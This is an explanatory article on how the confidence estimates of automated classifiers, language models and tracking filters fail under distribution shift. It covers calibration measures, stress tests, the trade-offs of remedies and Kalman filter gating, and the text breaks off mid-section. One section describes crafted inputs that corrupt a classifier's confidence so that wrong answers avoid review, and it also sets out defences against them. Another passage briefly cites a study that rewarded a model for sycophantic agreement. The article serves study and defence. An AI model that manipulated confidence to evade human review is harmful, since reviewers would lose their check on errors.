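# Confidence collapse in automated decision systems: causes, detection and fallback

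## What a confidence estimate promises and how it can collapse

Many automated systems, including diagnostic software, fraud detectors, content filters and some chatbots, give each output a number for how likely it is to be right. Often the system acts alone when the number is high and passes the case to a person when it is low. Confidence collapse is a sudden failure of that number. It may stop matching how often the system is right, stop separating right outputs from wrong ones, or drop in so many cases at once that people have to handle far more work than anyone planned for.

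An automated system might act alone when its confidence is at least 90% and refer all other cases to a person. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar arrangement for hospitals, in which doctors take over when a diagnosis network's confidence is low. Suppose the system handles 2,000 cases a week. In an ordinary week, it gives 1,000 cases a confidence of 0.9 and gets 880 of them right. The other 1,000 get a confidence of 0.6 and go to staff. The system therefore makes 120 wrong decisions that nobody reviews, close to the 100 the operator would expect at that confidence. The next week, the incoming cases change in some way, and the system gives 1,900 of them a confidence of 0.95 but gets only 1,045 right. It now makes 855 unreviewed wrong decisions, about seven times as many. Staff review 100 cases instead of 1,000, so someone monitoring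 only the workload would think the week had gone well.

### Calibration, and how to measure it

A confidence estimate can be a probability from a classifier, a percentage written out by a language model, or an expected error from a tracking filter, which combines predictions and sensor readings to estimate position or speed. Each is meant to be calibrated, which means that the stated confidence matches the observed frequency. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that reads eye scans. If it is calibrated, eight in ten of the retinas to which it gives an 80% chance of disease are diseased. Calibration matters even when the yes-or-no verdict stays the same, because a doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, though neither is likely to have it.

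An accurate model is not necessarily well calibrated. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on binary classification tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that newer networks, though far more accurate, were not well calibrated.

The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort N predictions into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin B, take the gap between average accuracy and average confidence, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

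$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

For the two weeks above, the sum is short enough to do by hand.

| Week | Confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 1,000 | 880 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010 |
| Before | 0.60 | 1,000 | 620 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010 |
| After | 0.95 | 1,900 | 1,045 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.380 |
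| After | 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 |

After the change, the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.02 to 0.385, which means the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grows from 2 percentage points to 38.5.

A low ECE can hide poor calibration within groups of cases, though. Suppose that half of the 1,000 cases at 0.9 came in by day, with 490 of 500 right, and half at night, with 390 of 500 right. The total is still 880 and the ECE is still 0.02, but the night cases are wrong more than twice as often as the confidence implies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built artificial data like this and got an overall calibration chart that looked nearly perfect while individual clusters were badly miscalibrated. They also tested twelve language models on four benchmarks and found that such hidden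 miscalibration was common, though it ranged from slight to strong depending on the model and benchmark. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so values from different studies are only loosely comparable.

### Why calibration is not enough

A system that is right 75% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 0.75 has an ECE of exactly zero, lower than the 0.02 of the working system above. But its confidence is useless for deciding which cases need a person, because the system never acts when the threshold is 90% and always acts when it is 70%. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in language models, gives the same warning. Risk scores can have the same problem. If 24% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 24% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor tell which patients are more likely to have it.

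The constant lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For a risk score, the comparison is between people who have the disease and people who don't. The example system scores about 0.67 before the change and 0.50 after it, so in the bad week its confidence gives almost no information about which answers to distrust.

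The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It penalises failures of both kinds, and lower scores are better. The working system scores 0.171 and a constant confidence of 0.75 scores 0.188, so the Brier score correctly ranks the working system as better, which the ECE does not. In the bad week the score is 0.400.

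Calibration and discrimination often go together in practice. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) compared ten fraud detection configurations and found that those with an AUROC of at least 0.94 had an ECE of 0.09 or less, while those below 0.88 had an ECE between 0.18 and 0.37. But one can fail without the other. If every confidence score in a system fell by 0.3, the ranking of cases, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same, but the scores would no longer be calibrated.

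### Distribution shift

The change between the two weeks is called distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to build or calibrate a system and the data it now receives. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter. They point out that a model calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on meaningfully different data, and that nobody can list all the possible shifts in advance.

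*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports on five classifiers for chronic kidney disease, trained on 400 patient records from a hospital in Vellore, India. On held-out patients from the same dataset, all five reached an AUROC of 1.00, and after correction their ECE was at most 0.022. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58 and the ECE rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. About 76% of the Boston patients did not have the disease, so a model that predicted near-certain disease for every patient would have an ECE of about 0.76.

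Eniolade acknowledges that this was a stress test on a tiny sample. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data, and the disease was far rarer in Boston (24% of patients against 62.5%). The result is a poor guide to how a well-prepared move between hospitals would go, but it does show that a perfect score on the original data is weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere.

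### Prediction sets and the assumption under them

A system can also express doubt by giving several possible answers, called a prediction set, instead of one answer with a number. Split conformal prediction is a common way to build prediction sets on top of any classifier. The procedure below follows *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025), with made-up numbers.

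1. **Score.** Set aside some cases with known answers that the classifier did not train on, say 99 of them. Score each as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true answer, so that a high score means a bad miss.
2. **Held-out quantile.** Sort the scores. For 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the sets should contain the right answer, take the score at position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
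3. **Prediction set.** For a new case, keep every answer whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. A skin photograph with psoriasis at 0.55, melanoma at 0.30 and eczema at 0.15 gets all three; with eczema at 0.10, it gets two.

The guarantee holds if the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that shuffling the order of all 100 would not change their joint probabilities. The new case's score is then equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it lands among the lowest 90 is at least 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that the guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data terribly, though such a model ends up with large sets.

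The guarantee therefore depends entirely on exchangeability, which distribution shift breaks. Rudner and Toner warn that the standard assumptions of conformal prediction would fail in the applications where people most want better uncertainty estimates. Coverage can then drop well below its target, as it did in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) when language models were calibrated without pressure to conform and then used under it. The 90% is also an average over cases, so it isn't guaranteed for the particular patient in the photograph.

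### One phrase, several meanings

"Confidence collapse" has no standard definition. Economists got to it early: for Morelli, Benzaguen and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Collapse in a Multi-Household, Self-Reflexive DSGE Model*, it is a sudden fall in the confidence of households, which a fairly mild worsening of the economy can set off. Nair and Sinaga (2025), in *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision*, have a "Confidence Collapse Lemma", in which the spread of a network's confidence over its correct answers shrinks to zero during training. (Their larger claim, that right-or-wrong feedback cannot teach calibrated and varied confidence, sits awkwardly with another lemma in the same paper, by which the true probability minimises the Brier score.)

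"Calibration collapse" is also used loosely. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) uses it for confidence that no longer tracks accuracy, especially when confidence is high. But the experiment, which rewarded a language model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, raised the expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance. The phrase there describes a feared outcome more than an observed one. Eniolade uses "collapse" for the failure of prediction sets at one hospital when they were built for another.

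For someone running a system, how confidence estimates fail matters more than what the failure is called. The estimates can fail in three quite different ways, and an alarm that detects one may miss the others.

### Confidence stays high while accuracy falls

This is the bad week from the opening example. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, produced a clean laboratory version of it. They trained a simple classifier to spot toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents a text, and then disturbed the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model. Accuracy fell to 51.7% on a balanced test, close to coin-tossing. Mean confidence only slipped from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors carried a confidence above 0.8. Outputs at 90% confidence were right 56% of the time. (A chart in the same paper has high-confidence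 outputs doing even worse at the largest disturbance, at 36%.)

The classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. The sign of the sum gives the verdict, and its size gives the confidence. Random disturbance flips the sign of many sums but does not systematically shrink them, so the verdicts become random while the confidence hardly changes.

Confidence collapse is hard to notice without correct answers to compare against, because reported confidence looks near normal and the review queue is steady or shorter than usual. The first sign may be outside complaints or a labelled sample that somebody happened to check.

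### Confidence becomes nearly constant

In one form of collapse, the confidence estimate stops varying from case to case. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small language models 524 trivia questions and had them give a percentage confidence after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the answers came with a confidence of 95% or more, and two of the models never gave a confidence below 50%. Most of the models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly.

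Engineers often repair poor calibration by rescaling, which means fitting a formula that corrects raw confidence scores. Rescaling cannot help much here because the formula gives equal inputs equal outputs. A thousand identical 95s become a thousand identical 70s, which may be calibrated but are no better at picking out the errors. Cacioli does not conclude that the models lack the information needed to identify errors. Harder questions got somewhat lower confidence on average, and a more detailed prompt might draw out more than the single bare instruction used in the test.

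Those models' confidence was flat from the start, so strictly speaking it didn't collapse, but training can also flatten a model's confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), the average confidence of a small Qwen model settled near 0.1 partway through training and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy kept improving. The likely cause is that the model reported 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 as if the scale ended at 10, and the training rewarded the mistake.

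A histogram of the confidence scores shows one tall spike. The answered share, the proportion of cases the system decides itself, is close to 100% if the spike is above the confidence threshold and close to zero if it is below. People can at least detect this form of collapse without knowing the correct answers, provided they plot the distribution of scores and don't just track the average.

### Confidence falls in many cases at once

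When confidence drops across all cases, the system soon passes most of its work to staff. In the example, if confidence in the 1,000 cases at 0.9 fell to 0.85, the weekly load on staff would double from 1,000 to 2,000 cases with no change in accuracy.

Direct measurements of confidence collapse are hard to find. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) provides the nearest experimental parallel. The experiment put small language models through a series of trials with one guaranteed failure and recorded the confidence they stated at that point. Under one set of conditions, Llama 3.1 8B reported zero confidence in all 18 runs. A Qwen model treated the same failure as an isolated event, and a Mistral model responded erratically. The experiment differs greatly from a working system handling real cases, but it suggests that one failure can reduce stated confidence to zero in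 some models and not in others.

A drop in confidence is hard to miss because the queue for human review fills up, but a full queue doesn't show whether the system is malfunctioning. If fog has blocked a camera's view, low confidence is correct and calibration may be intact; the problem is that there are too few people to review the cases. If a software update has only shifted the confidence scale, the system could have kept deciding those cases as well as before.

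### Why a slow change can have a sudden effect

A threshold turns a continuous confidence score into a yes or no, so a gradual decline in confidence can abruptly change how cases are handled. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases a week, with confidences spread evenly between 0.92 and 0.94, and sends any case below 0.90 to a person. If every confidence falls by 0.005 a week, no case drops below the threshold for the first four weeks. Over the next four, the number sent to people rises by 250 each week until it reaches all 1,000. Average confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.89 over the eight weeks, which would look like a gentle slope on most charts.

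The fall changes so many decisions because the scores are bunched together. If the same cases had been spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a fall of 0.04 would have moved only 8% of them across the threshold. Cacioli's models are an extreme case of bunching, with nine in ten answers at 95% confidence or above, and a small change of scale near that spike could flip almost every decision.

The classifier can contain a second threshold, since its decision depends on whether a sum is above or below zero. The toxicity experiment measured disturbance as the standard deviation of the noise added to each coordinate. Disturbances below 0.01 lowered the AUROC by less than 5%, while those above 0.02 left it near chance. In Sahoo and colleagues' formula, the signal-to-noise ratio falls with the square of the disturbance, so doubling the disturbance from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the ratio from about 11 to about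 2.8.

These disturbances are larger than they sound. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates adds up, by the same formula, to a vector about 0.6 long, compared with an embedding of length 1. The sharp drop does occur in the simulation, but the paper lists as an open question whether ordinary model updates move embeddings that far.

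## Stress-testing a classifier's confidence before deployment

Before deployment, developers can test how a classifier's confidence behaves on unusual inputs. They can take a labelled test set, degrade it in the ways they expect real inputs to degrade, and measure how accuracy and confidence change. They need to measure this because confidence does not reliably fall when inputs become unfamiliar, and in many neural networks it can rise.

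### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

A neural classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability usually serves as the confidence. With two classes, only the gap g between the two logits matters:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, become almost certain about inputs that are extreme enough. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Because the number of regions is finite, an input multiplied by larger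 and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate. For almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical weights in that region, one class's logit rises further and further above the others and its probability approaches 1.

Suppose the gap grows as 0.5t, where t is the distance travelled. At t = 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. At t = 10 the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, even if no training example is nearby, because the network extrapolates the gap linearly.

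Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides every logit by a constant, only moves the problem to larger values of t. With a constant of 2, the confidence at t = 10 drops to 92%, but at t = 20 it is back at 99.3%. A rule that passes low-confidence cases to a person also misses these inputs, because their confidence is high.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues still found noise images that were classified with high confidence. Tables of measurements often have no such limit, and a weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is a thousand times too large. To reduce the overconfidence, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised high confidence on them and on the nearby variations that produced the highest confidence. This lowered confidence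 on noise and on unrelated image collections while keeping roughly the same error rate on the original task.

Developers can't predict from any of this how fog or a cheaper camera will affect a particular classifier, so they have to test it under those conditions.

### The severity test

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) introduced this form of the test, using image corruptions from an earlier accuracy benchmark. A developer can run the test in five steps.

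1. **List the plausible degradations.** For a camera these might be blur, glare, compression and a new sensor; for a table of records, missing fields, wrong units and unfamiliar category codes. Real data from another site or device is better still, where it exists.
2. **Set about five severities for each.** Start with a change that is barely noticeable and end beyond anything expected in service. Have a person check whether the right answer is still recoverable. If it isn't, low confidence is the only acceptable result.
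3. **Degrade the test set and change nothing else.** The model, its calibration and its threshold should stay as they were on clean data. Apply the damage to the raw input, before any preprocessing, because that is where it will happen in service.
4. **Plot three things against severity.** These are accuracy, ECE and the error rate at each answered share. For the last one, sort the cases by confidence, keep the top 90%, then the top 80% and so on, and count the errors among those kept. Also record how many cases clear the planned threshold.
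5. **Find the severity at which the system becomes unacceptable.** The developer should fix the highest tolerable error rate beforehand. It depends on what errors and reviews cost, which a later section on passing cases on takes up.

Here is the third plot in miniature, with made-up numbers for 1,000 test images.

| Answered share | Cases answered | Wrong, clean | Error rate, clean | Wrong, degraded | Error rate, degraded |
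|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 400 | 40% |
| 90% | 900 | 45 | 5% | 351 | 39% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 185 | 37% |

On clean images, referring the 100 least confident cases to a person removes 35 of the 80 errors. On degraded images it removes 49 of 400, but 100 cases picked at random would have contained about 40. Confidence has lost most of its ability to separate correct classifications from errors, so having a person review the least confident tenth would make little difference.

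Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities to two standard photograph collections. They also tested classifiers of newsgroup posts and advertisement clicks, and in the advertisement data they randomly replaced category codes with increasing probability. Confidence estimates got worse as the shift grew, whichever method produced them, and methods that were well calibrated on clean data usually did not stay so on degraded data. The ranking of methods was mostly stable, but one method that did best on shifted images of handwritten digits was hard to get working on larger problems.

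Later results were more mixed. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that larger and newer image models stayed better calibrated under distribution shift, and hoped that good calibration on clean data would now generally carry over to shifted data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent image models were underconfident on clean photographs, and that their expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the corruption got worse. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, so at first it cancels out the underconfidence. ECE can therefore fall while a classifier becomes less accurate. The test should also plot average confidence minus accuracy, because the sign of that gap shows whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

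Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that results on artificial corruptions may not hold for realistic shifts. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, they tested 420 models on eight tasks with real changes of scanner, staining method, location or population. Hekler and colleagues found a similar gap between web photographs and medical images. On all four of their medical datasets, older-style convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of model generation. A published ranking of models is therefore a poor substitute for testing on one's own data.

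### Sixteen image encoders under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) made unusually thorough use of the test on satellite images. They compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs; the last was a baseline with random, untrained filters. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each, which is how many people use such models. None of the 152 earlier papers on satellite models that they reviewed reported a calibration measure.

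Four datasets involved putting a whole image into one of 10 to 45 classes, such as types of land use. Five more involved labelling every pixel. The researchers added three kinds of damage, each at five severities:

- **Cloud and shadow** covered from about 20% of the pixels up to the whole image.
- **Sensor noise** imitated the random errors of a camera's detector.
- **Motion blur** smeared the image over 3 to 21 pixels.

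The pixel-labelling tasks got only the noise and the blur, partly because one of those datasets already had cloud as an answer.

On clean images there was nothing to choose between the two groups of trained encoders. Two of the four classification datasets contain only ordinary colour channels, so every encoder received exactly the same input. On those two, clean ECE was 0.023 for the satellite encoders and 0.024 for the general ones. Under moderate cloud, the third severity, it was 0.44 and 0.25. The averages over all four datasets look much the same:

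| Condition | Accuracy, all 16 | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, general encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

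Almost all of the calibration error was overconfidence. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was only 0.15, which is unsurprising because cloud covered practically the whole image. But expected calibration error (ECE) averaged about 0.50 across the 16 encoders at that severity, so average confidence could have been as high as about 0.65.

Calibration on clean images was almost useless for choosing an encoder for damaged ones. Swin-Tiny, a small general-purpose model, had the worst clean ECE of the 16 encoders, at 0.064, but the best under moderate cloud, at 0.09. TerraMind, a satellite model, went from 0.027 to 0.51. The rank correlation between clean ECE and ECE under moderate cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For accuracy, it was 0.39. These figures are imprecise with only 16 encoders, but clean rankings became less predictive in the same way under all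 three kinds of damage. Calibration rankings also changed a lot when the classifiers had less training data, even when the images were undamaged.

The damage was artificial and the encoders were frozen, so full retraining might give different results. The gap between the two groups also has several possible causes. The satellite encoders differ from the general ones in architecture, size and training images, and the general ones were often trained on deliberately blurred and recoloured pictures.

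### Why passing cases on did not remove the errors

Lehmann and colleagues also let each classifier abstain on the 10% of images where its confidence was lowest. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank as the cloud thickened. It disappeared under the heaviest cloud, where the classifiers got only about 15% of the remaining images right.

A classifier that is usually wrong gains little accuracy by abstaining on a small share of cases, even if its confidence scores rank the cases perfectly. If 850 of 1,000 answers are wrong, abstaining on 100 cases can remove at most 100 errors. That leaves 750 wrong answers among 900 and raises accuracy only from 0.15 to 0.167. A gain near zero is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the confidence scores.

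A second, more informative measure in the study averages the error rate over every possible share of cases answered and subtracts what a perfect ranking would have achieved, so 0 is ideal. It was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 under moderate cloud and 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. Random confidence scores would give roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the same accuracies, so the measured values were about 25%, 50% and 70% of the random ones. The confidence scores still contained some information, but a system could have used it only by leaving most cases unanswered, which a fixed threshold doesn't do while confidence stays high.

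If a system acts alone when its confidence is above 0.9, the errors above that threshold matter most. On damaged images, 9.9% of cases were wrong with confidence above 0.9, even counting only those whose embeddings had moved more than the median distance from their clean versions. The share was 14% for the satellite encoders and 6% for the general ones.

The cause may be that the satellite encoders' embeddings hardly moved when the images were damaged. The similarity between clean and damaged embeddings was 0.82, against 0.61 for the general encoders, where 1 means an unchanged arrangement. If the embedding barely changes, nothing lowers the linear classifier's confidence, even though the details needed for a correct answer are gone. This is nearly the opposite of the theorem by Hein and colleagues, in which the logits grow as an input moves a long way. Lehmann and colleagues offer the rigid-embedding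 explanation as a hypothesis, because the evidence is a correlation across a few models. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had rigid embeddings but produced the fewest confident errors of this kind.

Lowering the threshold or raising it a little would not have fixed this. The system needs a signal other than confidence to detect that its inputs have changed, and a later section on monitoring covers such signals.

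### What the remedies cost on clean data

Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy. The developer divides all the logits by one constant, chosen so that the probabilities best fit a few hundred labelled cases. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy doesn't suffer. The method works very well on clean data. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, it cut the ECE of one recent model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But a constant fitted on clean images doesn't account for cloudy ones. For another model, EVA, it raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest severities, compared with no correction.

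A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. When the networks disagree, the average is less extreme, so confidence falls. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were the most robust method overall, with most of the benefit coming from the first five members. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration on both clean and shifted data, and that calibrating each member before averaging worked better than calibrating the average. The drawback is having to train and run several models.

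Ensembles helped much less in the satellite study. Under moderate cloud, they lowered ECE by about 0.02 on average, and they raised it slightly for four of the 15 encoders tested. One likely reason is that the five members were all linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder. They all received the same misleading embedding, so their predictions differed little.

Disagreement can also be an unreliable measure of doubt because it can shrink as models grow, as Kirsch (2024) showed in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. The clearest case is a set of groups of models, where each group averages its members' predictions. As the groups get larger, their averages converge and the disagreement between groups goes to zero, however little the members have learned about such inputs. Kirsch observed this after splitting 24 image classifiers into groups of different sizes. As group size increased, the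 groups also became gradually worse at detecting images from an unrelated dataset.

Widening the individual networks had a similar effect. Ensembles of ten wider networks disagreed less than ensembles of ten narrower ones, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, at about the same accuracy. Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble internally, though the experiments don't establish this. In the handwritten-digit test, wider networks were slightly better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, because the ranking of images by disagreement held even as the amount of disagreement shrank. An alarm that goes off at a fixed level of disagreement might never go off after a move to a larger model, so the developer has to choose a new level.

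A Gaussian-process probe replaces the final linear classifier with one that averages over a range of plausible functions. In the satellite study, it roughly halved ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy. However, it tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108, and the researchers needed several attempts to get it to fit reliably. A system that meets heavy cloud one day a year would be worse calibrated on all the other days.

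Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a simpler method. Adding a small number of unrelated images to the calibration data was the most effective way to improve a single model's calibration under distribution shift, but improving calibration under shift often worsened it on clean data.

One recent training method appears to avoid most of that trade-off. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) noticed that a model's calibration is often best early in training, then gets worse while accuracy improves only a little. They keep a copy of the early model and train the final one both to fit the right answers and to stay close to the copy's predictions. When they trained the language model Llama 3 8B on easy science questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.183 to 0.093 on harder science questions and from 0.254 to 0.125 on common-sense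 questions.

| Remedy | ECE on clean data | ECE under shift | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.094 to 0.016 (Hekler and colleagues, ConvNeXt) | 0.400 to 0.403 (Lehmann and colleagues, satellite encoders, moderate cloud) | A few hundred labelled cases |
| Deep ensemble | Improves (Roschewitz and colleagues) | Down by about 0.02 (Lehmann and colleagues, moderate cloud); larger gains with full networks | Several models to train and run |
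| Gaussian-process probe | 0.036 to 0.108 (Lehmann and colleagues) | Roughly halved under severe cloud | Harder to fit |
| Training towards an early copy | 0.065 to 0.017 (Xie and colleagues, easy science questions) | 0.183 to 0.093 (harder science questions) | Extra training; accuracy on the harder questions fell from 79.8% to 77.6% |

The rows come from different models and different shifts, so they illustrate the trade-off each remedy involves but can't be used to decide which is best. The shifts in the last row are mild compared with heavy cloud. The ordinarily trained Llama model still answered 72% of the common-sense questions correctly, while the satellite classifiers were right 34% of the time under moderate cloud. I expect some of the advantage to disappear under comparable damage, but Xie and colleagues also tested corrupted photographs, and their method had lower ECE than most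 competing methods at every severity.

### Inputs crafted to ruin confidence

Cloud and blur occur by accident, but a person who wants a wrong answer to pass without review can also alter an input deliberately, without needing to change the answer. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that tiny changes to images could make a classifier more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, giving an AUROC below 0.5, while leaving its accuracy intact. The attack worked with and without knowledge of the network, including against ensembles and a network designed specifically to decline doubtful cases.

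An attack that changes only a classifier's confidence leaves its accuracy unchanged, so anyone who monitors only accuracy will miss it. Newer systems have the same weakness. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images, with an attacker altering each model's confidence while its answers stayed the same. For short answers, no measure of confidence, from inside or outside the model, stayed both informative and reliable. For long answers, confidence measures still did better than chance on two of the four models.

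The two main defences are to calculate a guaranteed limit on the harm an attack can do, and to train the model on attacked inputs as well as clean ones, which is called adversarial training. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) derives an upper bound on the Brier score for any change to the input up to a given size, and an approximate bound on the calibration error. It also adapts adversarial training to target calibration, and reports that this can improve the guarantees.

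Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data. In a comparison on small photographs in ten classes, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports 85% accuracy on clean images for standard adversarial training. The ordinarily trained network in Xie and colleagues' tests reached about 95% on the same collection, though with a different architecture. Under an attack aimed at the labels, the adversarially trained model's accuracy fell to 54% and the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.78. The paper proposes a version of adversarial training meant to protect the confidence as well as the labels.

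Another defence, which needs less computation, is to average the model's output over many randomly altered copies of the input. In the vision-language tests, this seemed to hold against an attack prepared on another model, but it failed once the attacker took the averaging into account. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it is therefore a weak test. Where someone could gain from an unreviewed error, people should also check a random sample of the high-confidence cases, because an attacker can't choose which ones they check.

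## Checking a tracking filter that can reject correct measurements

A tracking filter uses its confidence to set how much each new sensor reading counts, and many filters discard a reading that is too far from the prediction. An overconfident filter can therefore discard the readings that would have corrected it. A classifier lacks this feedback, because its confidence in one image does not affect which image it receives next. Filters that rejected correct readings played a central part in the loss of a Japanese X-ray satellite in 2016 and the crash of a private lunar lander in 2023.

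### One step of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán introduced in 1960, is a standard tracking filter for spacecraft, aircraft and ships. It estimates where something is by combining a model of how it moves with noisy readings of its position. It also calculates a variance, the average squared error to expect in that estimate. A small variance means high confidence.

Suppose a filter tracks only the altitude of a craft that descends 10 m per step, and the last estimate was 5,010 m.

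1. **Predict.** The model moves the estimate to 5,000 m. The filter then enlarges the variance to allow for motion that the model leaves out. Call the result P, and say it is 100 square metres, a standard deviation of 10 m.
2. **Compare.** The altimeter reads 5,020 m. The difference between reading and prediction, here 20 m, is called the innovation. The altimeter's own error has a variance R, also 100, so the innovation should have a variance of P + R = 200, a standard deviation of about 14 m.
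3. **Weigh.** The gain is P/(P + R) = 0.5. It would be close to 1 if the prediction were much less certain than the sensor, and close to 0 if it were much more certain.
4. **Update.** The estimate moves by the gain times the innovation, from 5,000 to 5,010 m. The variance shrinks to (1 − 0.5) × 100 = 50, and the cycle starts again.

The filter calculates P from R, the allowance for unforeseen motion and the previous variance. This calculation does not use the readings, so a run of large innovations does not raise P. If engineers set the allowance too low, P still shrinks while the real error grows, a failure called filter divergence. With no allowance, P in the example falls from 100 to 1 after 99 readings, and the gain falls to about 1%. A reading 100 m from the prediction would then move the estimate by only about 1 m.

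Real filters usually track several quantities at once, with tables of variances and covariances in place of P and R. Spacecraft often use the extended Kalman filter, which approximates curved relationships as straight lines near the current estimate.

### How a gate can shut out the truth

Many filters also have a gate, a rule that discards any reading whose innovation is too large. The gate protects the estimate from a broken sensor. In *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, Carpenter and D’Souza (2025) add that a large innovation takes an extended Kalman filter outside the range where its straight-line approximation holds. They therefore consider a gate essential in that filter, but unnecessary in a purely linear one. The handbook also reports that NASA has never attributed a mission failure to an extended Kalman filter, over dozens of Gemini and Apollo-era missions and well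 over a hundred Space Shuttle flights.

In the altitude example, a gate of five standard deviations accepts readings within 71 m of the prediction. If P and R are right, it discards about one correct reading in 1.7 million. Suppose the true altitude jumps by 3,000 m because the ground drops away beneath the craft. The next reading is correct, but it is 212 standard deviations from the prediction, so the filter discards it and the ones that follow.

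With no accepted readings to shrink it, P grows. If it grows by 100 square metres per step, the gate widens as follows.

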